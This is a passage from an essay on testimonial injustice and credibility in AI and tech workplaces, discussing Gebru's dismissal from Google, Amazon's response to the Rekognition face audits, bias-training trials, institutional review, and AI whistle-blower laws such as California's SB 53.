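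The accounts of Mitchell's dismissal are compatible, because a search for evidence of discrimination can also break a security policy. No outsider has the records to tell whether Google would have dismissed another employee for copying the same files, which is the relevant comparison. Mitchell is white, so prejudice against Black people cannot by itself explain her dismissal, but hostility to women or retaliation against anyone who took Gebru's side could. Google didn't cite a dispute over the quality of her research, so that can't explain it.

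Men have also lost their jobs at Google after challenging its research. In 2022 it dismissed Satrajit Chatterjee, a computer scientist who had led a team questioning a Google paper in *Nature*. The paper reported that an AI system could lay out computer chips at least as well as human engineers. Google refused to publish the team's rebuttal, saying it did not meet the company's standards. Dean had used almost the same words about *Stochastic Parrots*. Google said it had dismissed Chatterjee for cause, and he sued.

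His case is a useful comparison because he was attacking a technical claim in the most technical part of the company. It suggests that Google can use the same ground against a man whose work has nothing to do with ethics. The comparison is imperfect, however, because the chip paper's lead authors were two women, and some colleagues said that he had spent years trying to discredit them. On that account, Google dismissed the person who was discounting women's work. Outside researchers still disagree about the chip paper's results.

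Blake Lemoine, who worked in Google's responsible AI organisation, lost his job the same year. He had become convinced that LaMDA, a Google language model, was sentient, and he went to the press when his managers rejected the idea. Google said he had broken its confidentiality rules. Few specialists thought his evidence supported the claim, so the disbelief he met may have been justified. Like Gebru, who wrote to several hundred colleagues, Lemoine went outside the usual channels after being overruled, publishing his conversations with the model.

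Google has also faced accusations of punishing activism in general. In the week Gebru left, Fortune (2020) reported that the US National Labor Relations Board had accused the company of using "terminations and intimidation in order to quell workplace activism". The background to the case included protests against work for the border agency and a walkout over sexual harassment. Laurence Berland, one of the dismissed workers, is a man. If Google does punish protest, that alone could have given it reason to dislike Gebru's email.

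More recently Alex Turner, a researcher at Google's AI laboratory, fought the company's plan to sell AI to the Pentagon. *Why I Left Google DeepMind* describes how he lobbied Dean over lunch and turned to the chief executive when nobody else responded. He had also drawn up a framework for such deals, but it was not evaluated. Google signed, and he resigned. He was a man who could put his case in person to Dean, by then the company's chief scientist, and Google had every reason to understand it, but his objection still failed. Google kept him on, whereas Gebru's job ended at once. But he had no paper for Google to retract, and he chose when to leave.

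Each of these men's cases differs from hers in some way besides race and sex. Together they make it hard to argue that only prejudice could explain how Google treated her. But they are too few to show that Google treats men and women alike, because the public hears only about disputes that someone chose to publicise.

### Amazon and the face audits

Outsiders could check the disputed facts in the Amazon case. For *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru had assembled 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. They used programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ to classify each face as a man's or a woman's. The programs' error rates reached 34.7 per cent for darker-skinned women and were at most 0.8 per cent for lighter-skinned men.

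Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test and published the results in January 2019. All three companies had improved. Microsoft's error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen from about 21 per cent to under 2 per cent, and IBM's from about 35 to 17. Raji and Buolamwini also tested Amazon's Rekognition for the first time. It made no errors on lighter-skinned men but misclassified about 31 per cent of darker-skinned women.

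Amazon was selling Rekognition to police forces. Its executives responded with several blog posts attacking the study, which VentureBeat describes as an attempt to discredit its two authors, both Black women. They made three main objections:

- The audit tested facial analysis, which guesses a person's sex, while police use facial recognition, which matches one photograph with another.
- It used an old version of the software and ignored Amazon's advice on how confident a result should be before anyone relies on it.
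- Amazon's own tests had found no significant differences between ethnic groups.

The first objection is partly right. A program can be bad at guessing sex and good at matching faces, and a careless reader of the audit might have concluded that Rekognition would misidentify 31 per cent of dark-skinned women suspects. The second also has some force against any audit of software that its maker keeps updating, but no law required customers to follow the advice. The third relied on figures that readers couldn't check, from a company that, unlike some competitors, had not let the government test its algorithm.

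More than 70 AI researchers signed a public reply defending the study and calling on Amazon to stop selling the technology to police. They included Yoshua Bengio, who had won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. In June 2020, after a police officer murdered George Floyd, Amazon suspended police use of the technology for a year, and later extended the ban indefinitely. The signatories lent their standing to Raji and Buolamwini, but their support did not make the study's figures any more accurate.

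#### What the government found

In December 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published tests of 189 facial recognition programs from 99 developers. The tests covered matching, the task that Amazon had said the audit left out. Many of the programs that check whether two photographs show the same person gave false matches 10 to 100 times more often for Asian and Black faces than for white ones. When programs searched a database for a face, Black women had the highest rates of false matches, which would make them the most likely to be wrongly accused.

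Some of the most accurate programs showed hardly any difference, and several developed in Asia did not have the usual problem with East Asian faces, probably because of the photographs they had learned from. Amazon had not submitted Rekognition, so the tests didn't measure its errors. But they showed that the pattern Buolamwini and her colleagues had found in one kind of face software was also common in the other, and that developers could largely avoid it. The auditors were right on the general point and deserved more credence than Amazon gave them in public.

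#### Why Amazon reacted as it did

Buolamwini had reported similar errors to Microsoft and IBM a year earlier, and both companies set about reducing them. If her race and sex had been enough to make a company dismiss her results, Microsoft and IBM should have dismissed them too. Amazon's circumstances were different because it was already in a public fight over selling Rekognition to police, and the audit gave its opponents a number to quote. Prejudice may also vary from one company to another, but the commercial explanation accounts for both the strength and the timing of Amazon's response.

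Low regard for ethics work is a poor explanation here. The audit was a set of measurements, the kind of evidence Widder says technology companies respect, and Amazon thought it important enough to answer at length. It is also unclear what Amazon's executives privately believed. If they accepted the results and attacked them anyway to protect sales, they resemble Ripley more than Greenleaf, and Fricker would not count deliberate deceit as testimonial injustice, although the damage to the two women's reputations would have been the same.

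Of the three facts, the Amazon case gives a good approximation of the deficit but no direct evidence of prejudice or its effect. Even this is more than one would expect from the sceptical argument. The philosophers doubt that a standard for credibility exists in single cases, but later tests can show that a speaker was right on the evidence she had, and that a hearer with the same evidence should have taken her seriously.

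### The "Abuse and Misogynoir Playbook"

In 2021 three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Katlyn Turner, Danielle Wood and Catherine D'Ignazio, argued that both disputes followed an old pattern. "Misogynoir" is Moya Bailey's word for the hatred of Black women in particular. Their "Abuse and Misogynoir Playbook", which grew out of conversations with Gebru, has five steps:

1. A Black woman scholar makes a contribution that upsets the status quo.
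2. People refuse to believe it, or doubt that she could have done the work.
3. They dismiss and discredit her, and may make her doubt her own judgement.
4. Over time they erase her contribution by excluding her.
5. They revise the story so that she hardly figures in it.

The playbook's examples go back to Phillis Wheatley, the first African American poet to publish a book, in the eighteenth century, and include the journalist Ida B. Wells and the novelist Zora Neale Hurston. In the Google case, Katlyn Turner identified the request to retract the paper as disbelief, Dean's email as an attempt to discredit Gebru, and the reorganisation of February 2021 as the last two steps. The reorganisation put Marian Croak, a Black woman and vice-president, in charge of ten teams that study technology's effects on people. Turner thought the change let the public believe Google had dealt with the problem.

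The playbook is right to answer the sceptical argument by looking for a pattern instead of trying to prove one case. But its cases were chosen because they fitted the pattern. A test would also have to include Black women whose unwelcome findings companies accepted, and white men whose findings met with the same five steps. Microsoft's and IBM's responses to *Gender Shades* are examples of the first. Chatterjee may be an example of the second, and so may the scientists whose work on the dangers of smoking was suppressed by tobacco companies, a comparison other people made after Gebru's departure.

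The authors say the violence of these tactics sets Black women's experience apart from that of other groups who challenge the powerful. This could be true even if the tactics themselves are common, just as many people experience rudeness at work but only some experience racist abuse. The Google and Amazon cases provide little evidence either way, because nobody has measured the abuse other critics received.

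Another problem with the fifth step is that Turner counts the appointment of Croak, a Black woman, to run the teams as revisionism, but appointing a white man would have seemed to confirm the playbook too. One could test for revisionism by looking at what the researchers were allowed to publish under the new arrangement. Gebru's old team had asked Google in a letter not to reorganise it, and to let it keep reporting to Samy Bengio, the manager she credited with protecting it. Google reorganised it anyway, and Bengio resigned that April. The new arrangement therefore didn't give the team what it had asked for, which is better evidence for Turner's reading than the change of leader.

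### Hinton's ranking

The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023 to warn that AI might become more intelligent than people and take over. CNN asked him about Gebru, who had raised concerns at Google more than two years earlier. He answered that it was easier to speak out after leaving, and that her concerns and those of others like her were less existentially serious than his. Meredith Whittaker, who helped organise the 2018 Google walkout, objected that Hinton had not spoken up when Gebru and Mitchell were taking risks.

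In the remark, Hinton ranked one danger above another by how bad it would be if it happened. He didn't say that Gebru was wrong about bias, energy use or anything else, though people often cite the remark as a famous man's dismissal of a Black woman's knowledge. Two people who agree on the facts can still disagree about such a ranking, because one gives priority to the worst possible outcome and the other to harm already occurring.

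Gebru ranks the dangers the other way. In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), she calls the claims about extinction overblown and says companies are using them to escape regulation. She told Duran (2026), in *The REAL danger of AI (w/Timnit Gebru)*, that she had suggested to Elon Musk in 2015 that climate change was the real existential risk. He replied that climate change would not kill every human but AI could.

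In the same interview she explains the fear of AI partly by who has it. She says that the letters warning of it usually come from men, and that billionaires worry about such things because they are too privileged to imagine anything else attacking them. The sex of the people who wrote the letters would be a poor reason to disbelieve them. Her remark about privilege is a claim from standpoint theory, and it applies to Hinton's ranking as much as to Musk's. Neither remark settles how likely the danger is. She has a stronger reason to doubt a warning from a company's chief executive, who may profit from it, but that reason is weaker for Hinton, who had just given up his job.

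Of the four explanations, real disagreement about the subject best accounts for what Hinton said. Low regard for ethics work may have contributed, since bias can look like a modest problem to a scientist thinking about extinction. Google's commercial interests are an unlikely motive because he no longer worked there. A single sentence can't show prejudice. Better evidence would be whether he and other senior scientists answered Gebru's warnings in 2020 as readily as they answered each other's.

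Her standing outside the company has hardly suffered. In December 2020 more than 2,600 Google employees and 4,300 other people signed a petition on her behalf. In 2026 she won a Right Livelihood Award, and Right Livelihood's *2026 Announcement* (2026) praises her for technology rooted in "justice, lived experience and human agency". A credibility deficit always exists with particular people, and neither those who signed the petition nor those who gave her the prize could publish her paper under Google's name.

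### Google's settlement with Black employees

In 2025 Google agreed to pay $50 million to settle a lawsuit on behalf of more than 4,000 Black employees in California and New York. April Curley, whom Google had hired to recruit from historically Black universities, began the case in 2022. She and others alleged that the company steered Black staff into lower grades, paid them less and denied them promotion. Google denied any wrongdoing.

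The sceptical philosophers would prefer this kind of evidence because it concerns thousands of people instead of one. It also supports Gebru's complaint that levels decided who mattered at Google, since a company that starts Black employees at lower grades gives their opinions less weight in every later meeting. This can happen without any prejudice in those meetings, because people who defer only to seniority still pass on the effect of a biased grading decision.

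But the settlement ended the case before a court could decide whether the evidence supported the allegations. It comes to less than $12,500 for each employee before lawyers' fees, which a company of Google's size might pay to avoid the cost and publicity of a trial. The allegations were about grade, pay and promotion, not about whether colleagues believed what Black employees told them. Neither low regard for ethics work nor the threat that any research posed to Google's business can explain the alleged treatment, because the group included people in all kinds of jobs. At trial, Google could have defended individual decisions as honest judgements of performance, and the court would have had to compare Black employees with others who did similar work equally well.

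## What would make organisations listen?

A settlement compensates people after they have been wronged. To prevent the wrong, Fricker proposes that hearers train themselves to judge speakers fairly, while others would change the rules hearers work under.

### Correcting one's own prejudice

Fricker wants hearers to have the virtue of testimonial justice, which means noticing when prejudice may have lowered their opinion of a speaker and correcting for it. *Engaging Epistemically with the Other* (Carmona, 2022) quotes her advice that hearers should raise the speaker's credibility to what it would have been without the prejudice. If they can't tell what that is, they can hold their opinion more loosely or suspend judgement, and if they have to decide, they can look for more evidence. Correcting for familiar prejudices may become a habit, but unfamiliar ones need deliberate thought.

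Critics such as Sherman, in *There's No Justice* (2016), doubt that hearers can recognise their own unjust judgements or work out how much credibility to add. Suppose the team lead realises that he gave the tester's report a credence of 0.5 partly because she is a woman. If he knew the shortfall was 0.3, he could raise his credence to 0.8. But he doesn't know, and adding 0.3 to every woman's report would mislead him. A report that he had fairly given 0.4 would rise to 0.7, and he would delay a launch for a fault that probably isn't there.

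A manager who looks for more evidence, for instance by asking someone to repeat the test, does not first have to estimate his own prejudice. Carmona recommends something similar. In her example, a physics teacher, Magan, suspects that the only girl in his class has not understood her group's project. Before marking her down, he asks her a question that only someone who understood it could answer, and she answers well. He then decides to question every student who presents in a group. Questioning everyone is important because a manager who asked only the women for further proof would be giving them extra work.

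Carmona also describes a wrong that better listening can't prevent, which she calls testimonial void. It occurs when people withhold information from someone because they assume she couldn't do anything useful with it. For example, engineers might not tell an ethics reviewer about a new design because they think she wouldn't understand it. This wrongs her before she has said anything they could disbelieve.

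Employers have tried to teach something like Fricker's virtue through bias training. *The Mixed Effects of Online Diversity Training* (Chang, Milkman and colleagues, 2019) reports a randomised trial with 3,016 employees of a global organisation, which compared a short online course on bias with a placebo course. The researchers tracked attitudes and real decisions at work for up to 20 weeks. The course changed attitudes but not behaviour among groups that had been less supportive of women, and it changed some behaviour among groups that already supported women strongly.

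A trial at the University of Wisconsin–Madison had a more encouraging result. In *A Gender Bias Habit-Breaking Intervention Led to Increased Hiring of Female Faculty*, Devine, Forscher and colleagues (2017) randomly chose which of 92 science, engineering and medical departments would receive a workshop on gender bias. Women's share of new appointments rose by an estimated 18 percentage points in the departments that received it and stayed about the same in the others. The difference narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance, so it could be partly luck.

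A workshop for a whole department may do more than an online course that people take alone. Neither trial tested whether anyone gave more weight to a woman's report, which is what Fricker's virtue of testimonial justice would require.

### Changing the institution

In *Epistemic Justice as a Virtue of Social Institutions*, Anderson (2012) replied to Fricker that individual virtue matters but social systems must also be just. Christman's *Comments on Elizabeth Anderson* (2012) sets out three sources of credibility deficits that Anderson thinks individual virtue cannot remove.

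Unequal access to the markers of credibility can keep people from being believed. Hearers reasonably use signs such as education to judge whom to believe, so if a society gives one group worse schools, even unprejudiced hearers will believe that group less. Seniority has the same effect if a company starts Black employees at grades that are too low, as a lawsuit against Google alleged, and only the company can correct those grades.

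Another source is ethnocentrism, the readiness to trust members of one's own group, which can be harmless until segregation gives one group most of the influence. Anderson's third source is the "shared reality bias", the tendency of people who spend a lot of time together to see things the same way. Engineers who have lunch together every day may all come to regard fairness complaints as edge cases, even if none of them is prejudiced, and each will find that the others agree.

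Anderson's remedy is integration, which means bringing people from different groups into the same inquiries. This is difficult in AI, where some groups have few members. Suppose a company has 1,000 AI staff, 200 of them women, in 200 teams of five. An even spread puts one woman on every team, where her colleagues may treat her opinion as the opinion of women in general. If the company instead puts two women on each of 100 teams, those women can disagree in front of their colleagues, but the other 100 teams have no women. Reorganising the existing staff can't solve this problem, though hiring more women would ease it.

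Fricker has since accepted part of this reply. Her abstract in the University of Bristol conference programme *Understanding Epistemic Injustice* credits Anderson with extending testimonial injustice from exchanges between individuals to structures. Christman also agrees with Anderson, but adds that rules need the support of the people who live under them. His example is affirmative action in the United States, which has met resentment from many white people who do not share its aims. Similarly, a product team that sees a fairness rule as an imposition can obey it on paper and ignore its purpose.

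### Trials of fairer procedures

Some procedures reduce prejudice without requiring anyone to become more virtuous. Uhlmann and Cohen (2005), in *Constructed Criteria*, asked people to assess a man and a woman for jobs such as police chief. Participants favoured the man by deciding that the job required whichever qualifications he had, not by rating the woman's qualifications as worse. The discrimination disappeared when they had to commit to the criteria before learning the applicants' sex.

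A company could apply this to product reviews by deciding in advance how large a fault must be to delay a launch. For example, it could refuse to release any speech-recognition feature that mishears one group more than twice as often as another. The team lead would then have to compare the tester's figures with a limit he could not change after seeing whose report it was. The rule would correct a first-order exclusion, in which people apply good standards badly, but it would not help the virtual-reality worker, whose company had no standard for the fault she had found.

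*When Performance Trumps Gender Bias* (Bohnet, van Geen and Bazerman, 2016) found that people relied more on candidates' past performance when they assessed them side by side, and more on stereotypes when they assessed them one at a time. Ethics reports usually arrive one at a time, so a review committee might judge them better in batches, if the delay did no harm.

Hiding names is less dependable. In France, the public employment service randomly sent anonymous or ordinary CVs to firms that had volunteered for a trial. Behaghel, Crépon and Le Barbanchon (2015), in *Unintended Effects of Anonymous Résumés*, report that the firms were less likely to interview and hire minority candidates when the CVs were anonymous. The volunteers may have been firms that already treated these candidates favourably, and without names they could no longer make allowances for a gap in someone's record. The effect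 of hiding identity therefore depends on how hearers would otherwise have used it.

All these studies concern hiring or promotion, and most cover short periods. A longer comparison of whole organisations supports Anderson. Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly (2006), in *Best Practices or Best Guesses?*, combined federal staffing records for 708 American private-sector workplaces between 1971 and 2002 with a survey of their policies. Training and evaluating managers on diversity was least effective at increasing the share of white women and Black people in management. Making people responsible for the results, such as through a staff position or committee, was most effective, and training worked better where such responsibility existed. The workplaces chose their own policies, so those that assigned responsibility may have been more committed from the start.

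### The power to stop a launch

Ethics workers who can stop a launch depend less on being believed. Ali and colleagues' interviewees wanted compulsory early reviews, modelled on security and privacy checks. Ayesha, the doctoral student, also wanted ethics staff to have the authority to require changes before launch. The few companies with such a system already required a committee to approve sensitive products.

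Under this arrangement, the team lead's opinion of the tester would no longer decide whether the feature went out, but the committee's opinion of her might. If engineers of the same background fill the committee, Anderson's shared reality bias could recur there.

Siva, the director who had never needed the fairness team, objected that a small team can't keep auditing every product. A preliminary assessment partly solves this problem by sending only the sensitive products to the committee. But it relies on product teams to describe their products honestly, and a team that wants to avoid a delay has a reason to describe a risky product as an ordinary one.

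Checklists have a similar weakness. Interviewees had mixed feelings about them. They said a checklist would not fix anything by itself but could bring a problem to the attention of an expert, who would then talk to the team. The benefit therefore depends on paying for experts. A rigid list can also create a second-order exclusion, in which the shared categories are incomplete, because a harm that no question covers will not be recognised as a harm. At the comment-page firm, a compulsory form would have helped the fairness reviewer only if she could add a question to it and somebody had to read the answers.

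Security and privacy are encouraging models, but both still rely on individual employees to champion them within software teams, according to earlier research cited by Ali and colleagues. Compulsory review may therefore raise minimum standards without ending the need for persuasion. Reviews without authority achieve little. In a survey by Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini (2022), 80 per cent of the auditors had made recommendations that the audited organisation did not carry out.

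Companies can also turn review powers against ethics staff. Google required approval for research papers, and it used that process to order Gebru to withdraw hers. A fair process needs published criteria, named reviewers, a right of reply and the same deadlines for everyone.

Dave, who worked in trust and safety, was once told that if a chief executive ever made one of the company's main targets about ethics or fairness, it "would have just changed everything". Managers would certainly notice such a target if their bonuses depended on it. But at the comment-page firm, a target to reduce wrongful deletions of Black users' posts would have rewarded the head of product for a fall he did nothing to cause. Kalev and colleagues found that evaluating managers on diversity had weak results, which is another reason to doubt that targets alone would be enough.

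Many of Ali and colleagues' interviewees wanted regulation, but some feared rules that treated every company alike. For example, a law that made every platform test for racial bias might require all of them to collect data on users' race. The interviewees described what they thought would help, and Ali and colleagues did not compare products before and after a company introduced compulsory review.

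### Protection for people who report

Dave left a company because he expected to become a whistle-blower there without protection. Some American states have since passed laws that protect whistle-blowers at AI companies, but these laws do little for people who report bias.

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the earliest of them. SB 53 covers frontier developers, companies that train AI models with more computing power than a set threshold. They may not punish certain employees for reporting that the company has broken the act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a "catastrophic risk". The act defines this as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

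- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- escape the control of its developer or user.

Bias is not on the list, however many people it harms. Suppose a medical model kept missing heart disease in women, and 500 of them died over two years. The deaths would not come from a single incident, and none of the three descriptions would fit them. Reporting a breach of the act doesn't solve this, because the safety plans it requires deal only with catastrophic risk. A fairness reviewer may also not qualify for the special protection, which covers employees responsible for the risk of "critical safety incidents", such as a model causing injury after its developer loses control of it.

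Californians who report bias must usually rely on the state's general whistle-blower law, which SB 53 leaves in place. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that this law covers employees in every industry, but only if they have reasonable cause to believe that what they report is illegal. It would protect a reviewer who told a government agency that her company's hiring software unlawfully rejected women, but probably not someone who complained that a headset showed white hands, which is unlikely to be illegal. The law also excludes contractors, who do some of the ethics work at technology companies.

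Where the law does apply, it eases the problem of proof that made the Google cases so hard to judge. An employee who sues must show that her report probably contributed to the company's action against her, but she does not have to prove prejudice. The company must then prove, by the stricter standard of clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same anyway. The state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, which is small for a company with more than $500 million in revenue, although the employee can also sue for damages.

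SB 53 also makes the larger developers set up an anonymous internal channel. They must give monthly updates to the person who used it and share the reports with directors every quarter. A similar channel for reporting bias could keep a speaker's identity from lowering her credibility. It would work less well for the only woman of colour on a team, since colleagues could probably guess that a report about her experience came from her.

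Other states have followed California closely:

| State | Protection for AI whistle-blowers | Does it cover bias? |
|---|---|---|
| California | Employees of frontier developers, since January 2026 | Only through general law, if the bias is illegal |
| Illinois | Similar protection, from January 2027 | Not under the AI act's definition of catastrophic risk |
| New York | None in its frontier AI law | No |
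| Connecticut | Employees of frontier developers | The act deals separately with bias in employment |

The information on New York comes from Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), which also describes Illinois's definition of catastrophic risk as virtually identical to California's. The firm presents Illinois's anonymous channel as an advance on California, but California's SB 53 already requires one. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the Illinois protections cover reports of catastrophic risk and of violations of the act.

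Connecticut's approach to employment may do more for people who test for bias. Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026) explains that a Connecticut employer can't defend itself against a discrimination claim by saying it used an automated tool, but a court may count its earlier bias tests in its favour. That gives companies a financial reason to employ testers, though it doesn't protect the testers from retaliation.

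Elsewhere, lawmakers have been moving away from regulating bias. Colorado replaced its broad law on algorithmic bias in May 2026, and Bloomberg Government's *Colorado Joins States Favoring AI Disclosure Over Audit Mandates* describes a wider shift among states from compulsory anti-bias measures towards telling people when a company uses AI. Where the law protects whistle-blowers only if they report illegal conduct, repealing a duty to prevent bias also removes the protection for reporting a breach of it.

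It is too early to say whether the new protections make anyone safer. From January 2027, California's attorney general must publish an annual summary of the reports received from covered employees. The summary will show how many people used the law, but not how many kept quiet.

### Saying what a number leaves out

Protecting a speaker does not make anyone understand her. Dotson thinks it may be reasonable to begin by asking people with more epistemic power to give some of it up, and also suggests reducing the effect of their faulty judgements. Concept Cartography's online glossary entry *epistemic power* quotes Dotson's definition, under which epistemic power is often tied to social, political and economic power but can be separate from them. A chief executive can therefore promote an ethics worker, and engineers may still not treat her interviews as evidence.

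Persuasion is hardest in a third-order exclusion, where the standards of evidence are unfit. Widder gives an example of such a standard from a lecture by Gebru. After Gebru proposed using an understanding of society and culture when collecting data for machine learning, someone asked, "What was the algorithmic component of her work?"

Widder proposes that people who already have standing in technical fields point out what their methods can't show, which he calls "humble technical practices". Most scientific papers already have a section on limitations, but it usually lists technical flaws, such as a small sample, that better technical work could fix. Under Widder's proposal, researchers would also say that another kind of knowledge may be needed and where to find it. Widder thinks this may be easier in talks and conversations than in print, and most effective when prominent people do it.

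He doesn't write a model card of this kind, but the comment-page firm's filter shows what one could contain:

| Part of the card | Contents |
|---|---|
| Result | The filter deletes 25 of every 1,000 harmless posts by Black users, down from 60 a year ago, and 20 of every 1,000 by other users. |
| What the figures count | Posts that users submitted. The figures leave out posts that users reworded beforehand or never sent. |
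| What they can't show | Whether Black users can now write freely. The firm has not changed the filter, so the fall may mean that people have learned to avoid it. |
| Other evidence | The fairness reviewer's interviews with 40 users about what they no longer write and why, with a link to her report. |
| Disagreement | The reviewer does not accept the fall as an improvement. The card gives her reasons in her own words. |
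| Next steps | Run the filter on last year's posts again, and ask users to share drafts they discarded. |

An ordinary card might stop after the first row. The other rows also lead to a better measurement, because the unchanged filter, tested on last year's harmless posts by Black users, would again delete 60 of every 1,000. The managers could then see, by their own standard, that the filter had not improved. Discarded drafts would also give them information that their logs don't contain.

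Widder offers no evidence that such cards change decisions, and managers may skip the extra rows as easily as other small print. The law does not require them either. SB 53 lets a company put its required report on a new frontier model into a model card, but the report does not have to cover how the model performs for different groups.

Ethics staff also take a risk if they state the limits of their figures while the sales department doesn't do the same for its forecasts, because their work will look less certain. The practice would be fairer if the company required everyone to state such limits, including what revenue forecasts leave out.

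Humble cards need people to supply the other evidence, and the easiest person to ask is usually an employee who belongs to the affected group. If the firm asks its only Black reviewer to explain Black users' experience on top of her job, this comes close to what Berenstain calls epistemic exploitation. It is also poor research, for the reasons Táíwò gives against deferring to whoever is in the room.

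Widder points out that academics may earn a salary for collecting accounts of harm, while the people who provide those accounts often get nothing. Paying 40 users $50 each for an hour-long interview would cost the firm only $2,000, and it would hear 40 opinions instead of one. The reviewer's time would cost more, which is a reason to make the interviews part of her job.

Paying users does not guarantee that the firm will learn anything from them. Widder warns that people whom companies invite to help design AI often have no say in the terms. If the firm pays the 40 users only to mark the filter's decisions as right or wrong, they can't tell it about the posts they never sent. They would need a say in what the firm asks, and the firm would need to consult them again after changing the filter.
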